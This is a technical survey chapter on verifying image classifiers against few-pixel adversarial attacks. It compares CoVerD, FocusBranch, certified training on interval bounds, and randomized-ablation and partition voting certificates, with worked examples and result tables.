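### Checking each block over its own ℓ₀ ball

Calzone and CoVerD both allow all the pixels in a block to change at once, so the allowed inputs form a box. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced this box in CoVerD with the block's own ℓ₀ ball, in which at most t of the block's pixels can change. The top-t rule handles this smaller set with almost no extra computation, and their tests on random blocks showed that it can verify larger blocks than the box rule can.

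The change preserves soundness because a few-pixel attack that fits inside a block also belongs to that block's ℓ₀ ball. It does not affect completeness, because the ball and the box are the same set for a block of exactly t pixels, so the final MILP step is unchanged.

The earlier example with 100 mid-grey pixels and t = 1 shows how larger blocks save work. Each pixel feeds one ReLU neuron, and fully brightening one pixel lowers the margin from 1 to 0.5. With the box rule, the bound for a block of k pixels is 1 − k/2, which is positive only for k = 1, so the verifier needs 100 blocks. With the top-t rule, the bound is 1 − (k + 1)/4, which is positive for k = 2, so 50 blocks are enough.

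Increasing the block size k reduces the number of blocks more when the pixel budget t is larger, because the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to kᵗ. Making blocks 20% larger reduces the number by a factor of about 2.1 for t = 4 and about 3 for t = 6. In the table of MNIST coverings, increasing the average block size from 60 to 98 pixels reduces the number of blocks from 30,941 to 4,681.

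Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compared the new version with CoVerD on the eight networks from their one-pixel tests. For each network, they used the largest budget on which CoVerD had been evaluated, which ranged from three to six pixels, and the first ten test images, leaving out those the network misclassified. Each run used eight A100 graphics processors with a five-hour time limit. CoVerD makes random choices, so they repeated every run with three seeds.

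For each network, they divided the sum of CoVerD's average times on the robust images by the same sum for the new version, excluding images on which CoVerD timed out in all three runs. The new version was 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16 over the eight networks. Because these ratios compare total times, they depend mostly on the slowest of the included images.

The next table gives times for six individual images. The ranges cover the three seeds, and image numbers start from 0.

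| Network and budget | Image | Robust? | CoVerD, minutes | With top-t, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, t = 5 | 7 | yes | 70–105 | 12 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, t = 5 | 2 | yes | over 300 | 72–73 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarially trained, t = 6 | 1 | yes | over 300 | 59–105 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, t = 3 | 2 | yes | 250–252 | 216–218 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, adversarially trained, t = 3 | 7 | yes | 221–225 | 156–158 |
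| MNIST, fully connected, t = 4 | 4 | no | 2–3 | 2–21 |

CoVerD timed out in all three runs on seven images. The new version settled six of them, but neither version settled the seventh, a Fashion-MNIST image with t = 5. The speed-up figures are harder to interpret because they exclude these images, which are some of the hardest cases. The 7.07 speed-up is for the small convolutional MNIST network and covers only five of its robust images. The new version took between 72 and 148 minutes on each of the three excluded ones. If CoVerD had finished each of them in exactly five hours, the ratio for this network would have been about 3.2. The true ratio may be higher, since it is unknown how long CoVerD would have needed.

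The two smallest gains were both at t = 3: 1.24 on the large MNIST network and, going by the individual times, about 1.4 on CIFAR-10. Larger blocks help less when the budget is smaller, which may be part of the reason. But the MNIST network is by far the largest in the test and the CIFAR-10 network is the only one for colour images, so the results don't show how much of the difference is due to the budget and how much to the network.

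The new version was sometimes slower than CoVerD, but only when both finished within minutes. In the individual timings, this happened mainly on images with an adversarial example, like the last one in the table. A verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, so its running time depends partly on how early it reaches a block that yields one. On one vulnerable Fashion-MNIST image, CoVerD took between 15 and 135 minutes depending on the seed, and the new version took between 6 and 23.

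Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also tested CoVerD with the looser t-times-top rule on the fully connected MNIST network. This version was slower than the original, which uses boxes, so the speedup requires the exact rule and taking the pixel budget into account is not enough.

All these verifiers still depend on proving large blocks. Deng and colleagues trace this to the requirement that a single block contain every changed pixel. FocusBranch removes that requirement. For an MNIST image and t = 5, the geometry with q = 13 gives 402,234 blocks of about 60 pixels, which would take seven minutes to check at 1,000 blocks per second. If the network is so hard to bound that only blocks of 20 pixels can be proved, the Schönheim bound implies at least 158 million blocks, which would take at least 44 hours at the same rate.

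## Splitting the ball by where the changes fall

CoVerD needs a block that contains every changed pixel, but FocusBranch requires only some of the changes to fall inside a chosen set of pixels. The rest can fall anywhere in the image, so one proof can cover far more attacks, as long as the bounds stay tight enough despite these unrestricted changes.

### Nodes and levels

Deng and colleagues call each subproblem a node. A node consists of a set of pixels S and a level l between 0 and t, where S has at least l pixels. It contains the images

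{ x in B : at most t − l of the changed pixels lie outside S }.

An attacker who uses the whole budget must therefore make at least l of the changes inside S. In the paper's example, the image has eight pixels, t = 4, S = {1,3,7,8} and l = 2. An image with changes to pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 belongs to the node, because only 5 and 6 are outside S. An image with changes to pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7 does not, because 2, 4 and 5 are all outside S.

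At level 0, all t changes can fall outside S, so the node is the whole ball and its bound is the plain top-t bound. At level t, no changes can fall outside S, so the node is the ℓ₀ ball of a single block, which is what CoVerD with the top-t rule checks. If S contains every pixel in the image, the node is the whole ball at any level. FocusBranch can therefore start from any level and still cover every attack.

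The levels in between are new. For an MNIST image and t = 5, the node with S = {a, b} and l = 2 contains every attack that changes both a and b, wherever the other three changes fall. Each pair belongs to 79 million sets of five pixels, so one successful bound covers all of them. Checking every pair takes 306,936 bounds, compared with 2.4 × 10¹² for checking every set of five pixels. But each pair's bound must allow for three other changes anywhere in the image, which on many networks makes it too loose to prove anything.

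### The bound for a node

As in the top-t rule, each pixel has a largest possible contribution to a linear function, and the verifier picks t of them:

1. Take the l largest contributions in S.
2. Take the t − l largest among all the remaining pixels, including those left over in S.

Adding these t contributions to the function's value at the original image gives the exact maximum. The minimum works the same way with decreases.

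The proof is an exchange argument. Each pixel's largest contribution is at least zero, since the attacker can leave the pixel unchanged, so some best choice uses all t changes. The node's condition requires at least l of these pixels to be in S. If the choice leaves out one of the l best pixels in S, it must include a pixel of S that is not among the l best, and swapping the two cannot lower the total. Once the l best pixels are included, the condition holds whatever the other t − l pixels are, so the best choice for those is the remaining pixels with the largest contributions.

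For the node in the paper's example, suppose changing pixels 1 to 8 can raise the function by at most 4, 9, 1, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2. (These numbers are invented, but they lead to the same choice of pixels as in the paper.) The two pixels in S that allow the largest increases are 1 and 7, and the two outside S are 2 and 4, so the function can rise by at most 4 + 3 + 9 + 8 = 24. Over the whole ball, the top-t rule picks pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6, which gives 28. The node excludes that choice because all four pixels are outside S. The next table keeps the same S and varies the level.

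| Level | Pixels chosen | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 28 |
| 1 | 1, then 2, 4, 5 | 27 |
| 2 | 1, 7, then 2, 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 1, 7, 8, then 2 | 18 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 7, 8 | 10 |

The node's bound is tighter than the top-t bound only if S leaves out enough of the strongest pixels. With S = {2,4,5,8} and l = 2, the rule picks 2 and 4 from S, then 5 and 6, and the result is 28 again.

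FocusBranch uses this rule to bound the range of every hidden neuron as well as the margins. The resulting lines around each ReLU are valid for the images in the node, which is all the node's proof requires, but they may not be valid for the rest of the ball.

### Two ways to split a node

When the bound for a node is not positive, FocusBranch splits the node into smaller ones. Deng and colleagues call a node a concrete node if S has exactly l pixels and a super node if S has more than l, and FocusBranch splits the two types differently.

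Each child of a concrete node adds one pixel to S and raises the level by one. With eight pixels, the node ({1,3}, 2) has six children, from ({1,3,2}, 3) to ({1,3,8}, 3). Together, the children cover every attack in the parent, because an image with a changed pixel outside S belongs to the child that adds that pixel, and an image whose changes are all inside S belongs to every child.

When FocusBranch splits a super node, the level l stays the same and S gets smaller. It covers S with blocks so that every set of l pixels in S lies inside at least one block. For example, it can split the node ({1,3,7,8}, 2) into ({1,3,7}, 2), ({1,3,8}, 2) and ({3,7,8}, 2), because these three blocks contain all six pairs of pixels in S.

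This is a covering design like CoVerD's, but it only has to cover sets of l pixels rather than t. With blocks of 20 pixels on an MNIST image, the Schönheim bound implies that at least about 71,000 blocks are needed for l = 3 and 158 million for l = 5. If t = 5, the blocks for l = 3 let the other two changes fall anywhere, so the verifier's bounds are looser and more blocks may fail.

Every split either shrinks S or raises the level, so the search must end. The last nodes it can reach are concrete nodes at level t, where only t known pixels can change. If the bound fails at one of these nodes, FocusBranch passes the box to a MILP solver, as Calzone and CoVerD do, so it is also complete.

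### Skipping nodes that are already safe

A concrete node with three pixels can come from three parents, one for each pair of its pixels. Each parent contains all of the node's images, so the verifier can skip the node if it has already proved any of its parents.

Suppose that t = 5 and that, on an MNIST image, the bounds prove all but ten of the 784 single-pixel nodes. Splitting those ten without any skipping would give 7,785 different pairs. But a pair needs checking only if both its pixels are among the ten, which leaves 45. The next level has at most 120 triples of these pixels.

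FocusBranch handles all the unproved concrete nodes of one level together on the graphics processors. It stores each node's pixels in increasing order and adds only pixels with a higher number than the last, so it creates each child once. It then drops any child whose parents are not all on the list of unproved nodes.

### Choosing where to start

Starting at level t instead of a lower level gives tighter bounds but more nodes. The best starting level depends on the network and the image, so FocusBranch chooses one for each image. It samples nodes of different sizes at every level and records how often the bounds succeed and how long they take. It then estimates the total time for each starting level and picks the level with the lowest estimate.

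The estimate has two parts. For super nodes, FocusBranch uses Calzone's dynamic programme. For the concrete nodes at the deeper levels, it needs to know how many will be left after skipping. If p is the share of sampled concrete nodes at level i − 1 that the bounds prove, it expects

C(n, i) · (1 − p)²

nodes at level i, where n is the number of pixels. If the bounds prove 99% of the single-pixel nodes on an MNIST image, the formula predicts about 31 pairs. A direct count is close to this, since 1% of 784 is about eight pixels, which form 28 pairs. At higher levels each node has more than two parents, but the formula still uses a square. Deng and colleagues call it inaccurate and say that it works in practice.

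Random samples can miss a few hard nodes among billions. FocusBranch therefore begins with a probe that follows the nodes with the worst bounds from level to level, up to 50 for fully connected networks and five for convolutional ones. If the probe finds unproved nodes at a level where the plan would use CoVerD's coverings, FocusBranch limits the average block size there to 15 pixels. Without the limit, FocusBranch might choose large blocks based on the samples and then have to split them many times to isolate the hard cases.

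### Results on 13 networks

Deng and colleagues tested six fully connected and seven convolutional networks. Eight come from CoVerD's experiments. The other five are fully connected MNIST networks that they trained to resist few-pixel changes, which generally makes networks easier to verify. Each test case was one image with one pixel budget, and they left out cases with a known adversarial example. They used four H100 graphics processors and a limit of 30 minutes per case, or an hour for the largest network. FocusBranch verified 2,799 of the 3,189 cases, or 87.8%.

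The next table covers the 11 networks tested at every budget from three to six pixels. These networks classify 1,058 of the test images correctly.

| Budget t | Adversarial example known | Proved by FocusBranch | Left open | Proved by CoVerD with top-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 940 | 0 | 940 |
| 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 | 782 |
| 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 | 375 |
| 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 | 131 |

At three pixels, every image is either successfully attacked or proved robust, whether the verifier is FocusBranch or CoVerD with the top-t rule. At five pixels, FocusBranch proves 641 of 740 candidate cases, CoVerD with the top-t rule proves 375, and the original CoVerD, which treats each block as a box, proves 100. At six pixels, more than a quarter of the images remain undecided even with FocusBranch.

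The results at six pixels vary widely between networks. FocusBranch proved 55 of 62 candidates on the small adversarially trained convolutional network for MNIST, but only 4 of 47 on the medium one for Fashion-MNIST. Training also made a difference, as FocusBranch proved 13 of 59 candidates on the fully connected MNIST network from CoVerD's tests and 29 of 60 on a version retrained against few-pixel changes.

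Deng and colleagues also gave the complete problem to a MILP solver. The solver proved none of the cases on the convolutional networks and 1,245 on the fully connected ones, where FocusBranch proved 1,599. That 1,245 is better than one might expect, because CoVerD with the top-t rule proved only 1,235 of the same cases. In the earlier comparison by Calzone's developers, a MILP verifier already struggled at three pixels. Most of the fully connected networks here are new and trained for this kind of attack, which may explain the difference.

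Only 206 of FocusBranch's 2,799 proofs (7.4%) used the MILP solver. When Deng and colleagues replaced it with α,β-CROWN on their smallest network at t = 3, the runs took ten times as long on average.

### What the time limit does to the comparison

All these verifiers are complete, meaning that each would settle every case given enough time, so the counts measure how much each can prove in 30 minutes. Shapira and colleagues gave CoVerD five hours per image, and in their hardest tests, at five and six pixels, it settled 73% of the cases, a figure that includes vulnerable images. Their networks and hardware were different, but CoVerD's much lower count here, 100 out of 740, suggests that many of its failures are proofs that ran out of time.

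Across all 13 networks, FocusBranch left only two images undecided at t = 3, one on the large MNIST network and one on CIFAR-10. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen had already proved both robust with the top-t version of CoVerD, in about 3.6 and 2.6 hours. FocusBranch might have proved them too with more time.

Leaving out cases with known attacks raises the percentages. At five pixels, FocusBranch proved 87% of the candidates but 61% of the correctly classified images. The tests also provide little evidence of how quickly the verifiers find adversarial examples. FocusBranch is not designed to find them quickly, since it works through the nodes level by level and reaches the MILP solver late. Deng and colleagues recommend running an attack first.

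The average times are hard to compare because each verifier's average covers only the cases it proved. On the smallest network at six pixels, FocusBranch averaged 53.5 seconds over 49 proofs, and CoVerD with the top-t rule averaged 33.1 seconds over 19. FocusBranch's average therefore includes many cases that the other verifier never finished.

### Where the speed comes from

FocusBranch bounds hundreds or thousands of nodes at once on each graphics processor, whereas CoVerD with the top-t rule uses several processors but bounds one block at a time on each. To test the new way of splitting without this advantage, Deng and colleagues ran both tools on a single processor with all parallel work turned off. They used budgets of five and six pixels, except for the large MNIST network and the CIFAR-10 network, where they used three. FocusBranch proved 432 cases, compared with 352 for CoVerD with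 the top-t rule.

The next table breaks these figures down by network. Its second column, from the main experiment, gives the share of FocusBranch's five-pixel proofs that started below level t, where its search differs from CoVerD's.

| Networks | Proofs starting below level t | FocusBranch, no parallel work | CoVerD with top-t, no parallel work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four new fully connected, 384 to 1,536 neurons | 259 of 259 | 268 | 174 |
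| Two fully connected, 1,000 neurons each | 31 of 108 | 24 | 23 |
| Seven convolutional | 1 of 274 | 140 | 155 |

FocusBranch's remaining advantage comes entirely from the four new networks, where it almost always starts at a lower level. On the other nine, it proved 164 cases and CoVerD with the top-t rule proved 178. On the convolutional cases that both tools proved, FocusBranch was only 1.1 times as fast as CoVerD, compared with 11.5 times with parallel work. So its large lead on convolutional networks in the main results comes mainly from batching, which Deng and colleagues acknowledge is routine engineering.

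The test puts FocusBranch at some disadvantage because it also had to plan with far fewer samples. Small differences in the counts mean little. On one network, repeating the same run changed FocusBranch's count from 15 to 18 and CoVerD's from 18 to 12. Deng and colleagues attribute this to noise in the measured times, which decides the plan when several block sizes look equally good. A later version of FocusBranch fits smooth curves to the samples and chose the same plan each time in their tests, but the published results come from the earlier version.

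The lower levels help little with convolutional networks because, as in the one-pixel tests, a single free change gives every early neuron a wide range. At level t, the changes must stay inside the block, so a neuron whose patch of the image contains no pixel of the block is constant. The planner starts at level t because the bounds succeed much more often there.

An ablation study found similar results on a 1,000-neuron fully connected network retrained against few-pixel changes, with 70 candidate cases at t = 5. The full method proved 61 cases. It proved 49 when it always started at level 0 and only added pixels one by one, and 56 when it always started at level t and only split blocks. Choosing the level for each image thus added five proofs over the better fixed choice. CoVerD with the top-t rule, which also works only at level t, proved 31 of the same cases, so most of the gain from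 31 to 61 appears to come from the faster implementation.

### The largest networks and budgets

By late 2026, the largest network with complete few-pixel proofs in these experiments had 34,688 neurons. FocusBranch proved it robust on eight of nine MNIST images at t = 3, taking between five and 52 minutes each. The largest budget was six pixels, on grey images and networks of at most 4,504 neurons. For colour images, the tests went up to three pixels, on a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons. Five of the ten images were candidates, and FocusBranch proved robustness for four. Three of those proofs took under two and a half minutes each.

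These networks are small compared with those used in box verification, where α,β-CROWN can handle the 138-million-parameter VGG16. Deng and colleagues expect further progress from tighter bounds on each node. FocusBranch keeps the slopes of its ReLU lines fixed. It could optimise them as α-CROWN does without changing how it splits, but each node would take longer.

Reusing work between blocks has helped less so far. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) store neuron ranges from which the rest of a proof is known to succeed. The verifier can then stop early on any later block whose ranges fit inside the stored ones. On coverings for t = 3, their method was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier version of the idea.

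### Proving a network correct for every sparse signal

Splitting by adding one pixel at a time has a precedent outside image classification. *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar search to prove that a network solves a whole mathematical task, rather than that it keeps its label around one image.

Compressed sensing recovers a vector x with n entries from fewer than n measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. This is possible only because most entries are 0. In the main experiments, exactly five entries are non-zero, each between a known minimum and 1. The network receives the measurements and returns one score per entry, which should be positive if the entry is non-zero and negative if it is 0. Once the non-zero positions are known, solving linear equations gives the values of those entries. The network is correct if every score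 has the right sign for every permitted vector.

The permitted vectors form a union of boxes, one for each choice of five positions, much like the ℓ₀ ball. Bunel and colleagues bound the scores by linear bound propagation with a rule close to top-t. The rule computes the least each entry could add to a linear function if it were non-zero, then sums the five lowest results. For example, if three entries have weights 4, 1 and −2, and exactly two must be non-zero with values between 0.5 and 1, the least they could add is 2, 0.5 and −2 respectively. The function's minimum is the sum of the two lowest, −1.5. The 0.5 is included even though it raises the total, because a second entry has to be non-zero. In a few-pixel attack, the attacker could leave that pixel unchanged.

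When the bound fails, the search splits into cases by which position, from left to right, holds the next non-zero entry, and sets the skipped positions to 0. With five positions and two non-zero entries, the case where position 1 comes first contains four patterns, the case where position 2 comes first contains three, and so on, for ten in total. Bunel and colleagues prefer this to splitting on whether a single entry is zero, which divides the patterns very unevenly. With 50 entries, five of them non-zero, there are 2.1 million patterns, and 1.9 million of them remain if one given entry is 0. Once all five positions are fixed, the search repeatedly halves the box along its longest side as needed, instead of calling a MILP solver.

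Fixing the skipped positions at 0 makes the bounds slightly tighter and keeps the cases from overlapping. Deng and colleagues considered doing this in FocusBranch but decided against it, partly because it would prevent them from skipping nodes. If the case "position 2 comes first" assumes that position 1 is 0, a proof of it does not cover vectors in which both are non-zero. In FocusBranch, a proof for pixel 2 covers every attack that changes pixel 2, including those that also change pixel 1.

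Bunel and colleagues proved their networks completely correct for vectors with 30, 40 and 50 entries. They believe these are the first networks that an automated verifier has proved correct for a precisely defined computational task. The proofs took from seconds to hours, and took longer with fewer measurements. Learning the measurements together with the network made the proofs much faster.

In one setting with 30 entries and 15 measurements, they compared a verified network with basis pursuit, the standard method, which picks the vector with the smallest ℓ₁ norm consistent with the measurements. A MILP solver found a permitted vector that basis pursuit gets wrong, while the network is correct on every permitted vector. The network has an advantage in this comparison because its training uses the known minimum for non-zero entries, which basis pursuit doesn't use.

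The relatively small number of patterns helps explain why complete proofs were possible for these networks. There are about a million times as many ways to choose five pixels from an MNIST image as to choose five entries from 50. Bunel and colleagues also kept the networks small and trained them to be easy to verify, whereas people verifying image classifiers often have to work with the network they are given.

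## Certificates that change the classifier

Complete verifiers analyze a network without changing it, and in published experiments they have handled attacks on up to six pixels. Someone who can change the classifier has two other options. One is to train the network so that quickly computed bounds are tight enough to prove robustness. The other is to have a network classify many copies of the image, each with most of its pixels missing, and take a vote. Both have produced guarantees for ten pixels or more, but only for the new classifier.

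### Training on the bounds

Chiang and colleagues certify few-pixel robustness with interval bounds, which are usually loose. But the bounds depend on the network's weights, so training can tighten them. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the correct label's score is well above the others. Chiang and colleagues put the worst case into this loss instead of the actual scores. If mⱼ is the computed lower bound on the margin of the correct label y over label j, the loss is

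log( 1 + the sum of exp(−mⱼ) over all labels j ≠ y ).

Suppose there are two wrong labels and the bounds are 1.2 and −0.5. The loss is log(1 + 0.30 + 1.65) = 1.08. If training raises the second bound to 2, the loss falls to 0.36 and the bounds prove the image robust.

Training on this loss is unstable, so Chiang and colleagues start with zero-width intervals and gradually widen them. They also bound each margin directly instead of subtracting the bounds on two scores. For example, if a neuron h lies between 0 and 1 and the two scores are 3h + 1 and 2h, subtracting the separate bounds gives a lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1, but the margin is h + 1, which is at least 1.

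The table gives their results for few-pixel attacks, with a separately trained network for each budget. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that the bounds prove robust.

| Budget t | MNIST, clean | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
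| 1 | 98.4% | 96.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 90.8% | 42.2% | 31.2% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 86.8% | 37.0% | 25.6% |

On MNIST, a single interval calculation over the whole ball proves 86.8% of the images robust to ten changed pixels, without any blocks or MILP calls. On networks that had not been trained this way, even the tighter top-t bounds often failed at one pixel. The networks trained this way are small and fully connected, however, and Chiang and colleagues call the results preliminary. With convolutional networks, certified accuracy fell from 90.8% to 75.9% on MNIST at t = 4 and from 25.6% to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 at t = 10. They had already enlarged the first layer's filters from 3 × 3 to 11 × 11 pixels so that a few pixels would make up a smaller part of each neuron's input.

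The CIFAR-10 networks also lose a lot of clean accuracy, and their guarantees may be weaker than the table suggests. The formula for the guarantees assumes one channel per pixel. If we apply it to a colour image as written, it counts changed channel values rather than changed pixels, and ten changed values can lie in as few as four pixels.

The program auto_LiRPA supports the same kind of training with an ℓ₀ ball as the input set. Deng and colleagues used its settings to retrain a 1,000-neuron MNIST network that they also verified in its original form. The original network labels 99 of the 100 test images correctly, and the retrained one all 100.

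| Budget t | Attack succeeds, original | Attack succeeds, retrained | FocusBranch proves, original | FocusBranch proves, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 91 | 89 |
| 4 | 17 | 20 | 81 | 80 |
| 5 | 31 | 30 | 47 | 61 |
| 6 | 40 | 40 | 13 | 29 |

Retraining barely changed how many images the σ-zero attack could break, but it more than doubled the number of proofs at six pixels and cut the average time per proof at four pixels from 82 to 30 seconds. So in this case, retraining mainly made the network easier to verify. This is only one pair of networks, and a stronger attack might show that one is more robust than the other.

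Training on adversarial examples aims to make attacks fail, not to make proofs easier. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports accuracies of 61.2% to 65.5% for several such methods when an ensemble of attacks could change 20 pixels. These accuracies are measured, not guaranteed, so a better attack could lower them.

### Making a trained network easier to verify

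A trained network can also be simplified. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, do this by setting many of its weights to zero. They solve a linear programme for each layer in turn, minimising the sum of the absolute values of the weights and biases. The constraints require that a set of validation images keep their labels, that every neuron in the layer keep nearly the same output on these images, and that no neuron switch between active and inactive.

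They tested the method on attacks that change every pixel by up to 0.02. On a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, a DeepPoly verifier proved 33.5% of 200 MNIST images robust before the simplification and 85% after it. On a network with eight layers of 200 neurons, the share rose from 0.5% to 22%. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed in the same range. Deleting the smallest weights, a common way to shrink networks, helped much less.

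On their smallest network, they also ran an exact verifier on 1,800 pairs of an image and a wrong label. It found proofs for 41 pairs on the original network and 1,237 on the simplified one. For 269 of these 1,237 pairs, the original network had a counterexample, so the simplified network was more robust as well as easier to verify.

These gains may not carry over to few-pixel attacks, which Baninajjar and colleagues did not test. When every pixel can change by the same small amount, the range of a first-layer neuron depends on the sum of its absolute weights, which the linear programme minimises. When an attacker can change only t pixels, the range depends on the t largest contributions. For example, one neuron might have ten weights of 0.1 and another a single weight of 1. If every pixel can change by 0.02, each neuron's input can change by 0.02. If only one pixel can change, but by as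 much as 1, the first neuron's input can change by 0.1 and the second's by 1. Making the weights sparse could therefore leave a network more exposed to few-pixel attacks.

### Voting on incomplete images

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, leave the network's internals alone and change how it makes a prediction. Their method, randomized ablation, works as follows:

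1. Choose r pixels at random, keep them, and mark all the others as missing.
2. Classify the incomplete image with a base network, which has been trained on images of this kind.
3. Repeat this many times and return the label with the most votes.

The base network's input must distinguish a missing pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi therefore encode each grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and each missing pixel as (0, 0), which matches no shade of grey.

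The certificate relies on the fact that most of the incomplete images contain none of the attacker's changes. Let p be the share of all possible choices of r pixels for which the base network returns the label y. Now make the same choice on the original image and on an attacked one. If it includes none of the changed pixels, the two incomplete images are identical and so are their votes. An attacker who changes t of n pixels can therefore lower p by at most the chance that a random choice includes at least one changed pixel:

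Δ = 1 − C(n − t, r) / C(n, r).

If p − Δ is more than ½, the label y keeps its majority whatever the attacker does.

Take an MNIST image with 784 pixels, of which we keep 45, and an attacker who can change eight. The chance of avoiding all eight is

739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777 ≈ 0.622,

so Δ ≈ 0.378, and the label must have more than 87.8% of the votes. For nine changed pixels it needs 91.4%. At 12 pixels Δ exceeds ½, so with r = 45 even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than 11.

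The derivation uses only the base network's votes, so the network can be any size. It doesn't relax the neurons or take a convex hull, either of which could make the certificate looser.

There are too many ways to choose 45 pixels to try them all, so Levine and Feizi estimate p by sampling. They use 1,000 incomplete images to find the leading label and another 10,000 to compute a lower bound on p. If 9,000 of the 10,000 votes are for that label, the bound is about 89.5%, which is enough to certify the image against changes to eight pixels but not nine. The bound holds with 95% confidence, so the probability of a wrong certificate is at most 5% for each image. Using 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence lowered this limit to 0.1% without changing the median results on MNIST and ImageNet.

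The certificate also applies to the vote over all choices of pixels, but a user sees only the vote over a sample of them. The two can differ when the vote is close, so the classifier abstains then.

### How many pixels to keep

Keeping more pixels makes the base network more accurate but also makes the incomplete images more likely to include a changed pixel. The next table shows the trade-off on MNIST. The median certificate is the largest budget for which at least half of all test images have a certificate for the correct label. The last column follows from the formula for Δ.

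| Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certificate | Limit with a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

On CIFAR-10, keeping 75 of the 1,024 pixels gave a median certificate of seven pixels and an accuracy of 78.3%, compared with 93.0% for the same kind of network without voting. On 400 ImageNet photographs, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave a median certificate of 16 pixels and an accuracy of 61.0%, compared with about 76% without voting.

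The ImageNet budget is larger because the base network can classify an image from a smaller share of its pixels, 2% instead of about 6% on MNIST. Among the ImageNet photographs with a certificate for the correct label, the median certified budget was 33 pixels, almost the limit of 34 for a unanimous vote. Keeping only 500 pixels raised this median to 63, but it lowered accuracy to 52.8% and the median over all photographs to zero.

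Voting also made the MNIST classifier harder to attack in practice. An attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed against the voting classifier, compared with nine against an ordinary network, even though Levine and Feizi counted an abstention as a success for the attacker. The median certificate was only eight pixels, and the gap between eight and 31 may be due to a loose certificate, a weak attack or both.

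Chiang and colleagues tested both ablation and training on bounds at budgets of one, four and ten pixels. On MNIST, ablation certified 90.3%, 79.1% and 29.2% of the images, fewer than training on bounds did at every budget. Keeping a different number of pixels would not have closed the gap at ten pixels, since none of the settings that Levine and Feizi tried certified a median of more than eight pixels. On CIFAR-10, ablation certified 68.6%, 61.3% and 45.0%, far more than training on bounds. Ablation could use ResNet-18, a much stronger image classifier than the small networks for which interval bounds work.

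### Voting without random samples

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, remove the randomness by dividing the pixels into separate sets and training a small network on each set. A changed pixel then affects only one network and therefore at most one vote. If 45 of 60 networks vote for "7" and ten vote for "1", each changed pixel can reduce the lead of 35 by at most two, by moving one vote from "7" to "1". After 17 changes, "7" still leads by 28 to 27 at worst, so changing 17 pixels cannot change the label. In general, the certified number of pixels is half the lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

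This guarantee is deterministic and needs only one run of each small network. It also holds if the attacker tampers with the same pixels throughout the training images, because each altered pixel still reaches only one network. But with 60 networks, each would receive only about 13 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. Using fewer networks would give each one more pixels but lower the largest possible certificate, which is about half the number of networks.

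Votes for a third label are wasted in this scheme, so Hammoudeh and Lowd also use a run-off, in which each network votes for whichever of the two leading labels it scores higher. In their tests, the method had a median certificate of 12 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. An improved version of randomized ablation, with a tighter analysis from 2022, had a median of 10 on both. Hammoudeh and Lowd report little or no loss of accuracy compared with ablation, and their method was up to 3,000 times as fast.

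*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) extends the idea from pixels to named concepts. It examines classifiers that detect a list of concepts in an image and then derive the label from that list. It certifies them against changes to a few concepts by flipping concepts at random. As with pixel ablation, more noise can increase the certified number of changes while lowering accuracy.

### Comparing the guarantees

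The table sets out what each kind of certificate covers and what it costs.

| | Complete verification (FocusBranch) | Training on interval bounds | Randomized ablation | Separate pixel sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier covered | the given network | a specially trained network | a vote by one network on many incomplete images | a vote by many small networks |
| Certainty | deterministic | deterministic | stated confidence, such as 95% | deterministic |
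| Cost of a prediction | one run | one run | thousands of runs | one run of each small network |
| Cost of a certificate | seconds to an hour | one interval calculation | about 11,000 runs | none beyond the prediction |
| Largest images in the tests | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 | 32 × 32 |

Levine and Feizi argue for voting because many formal methods require a lot of computation, and their ImageNet results support their argument. Deng and colleagues accept that such certificates are strong, but object that they change how the classifier predicts and slow down every prediction. They aim to verify ordinary networks instead. Shapira and colleagues present CoVerD as filling a gap, because smoothing methods already gave probabilistic guarantees for ℓ₀ balls but very little work had addressed deterministic ones.

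Which running time matters more depends on when someone needs the certificate. To assess a network before release, a verifier can spend half an hour on each of 100 test images, and the network then runs at full speed. But those proofs do not cover images that arrive later. A system that needs a certificate for every new image would have to run the verifier on each one, and 11,000 runs of a network may well be quicker. A certificate for a new image is useful even if the image has already been attacked. If it covers changes to t pixels and the attacker changed at most t, the unaltered image lies inside the ball, so the classifier gives it the same label.

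The published budgets are hard to compare partly because they are based on different statistics. Papers on voting usually report a median over all test images, while papers on complete verification report the number of proofs at a fixed budget. We can sometimes convert one into the other. On one small adversarially trained MNIST network, FocusBranch proved 55 of 100 test images robust at six pixels, so the median certificate is at least six. Randomized ablation had a median of eight in its original form and ten with the later analysis. The difference is smaller than one might expect, especially since FocusBranch was tested only up to six pixels.

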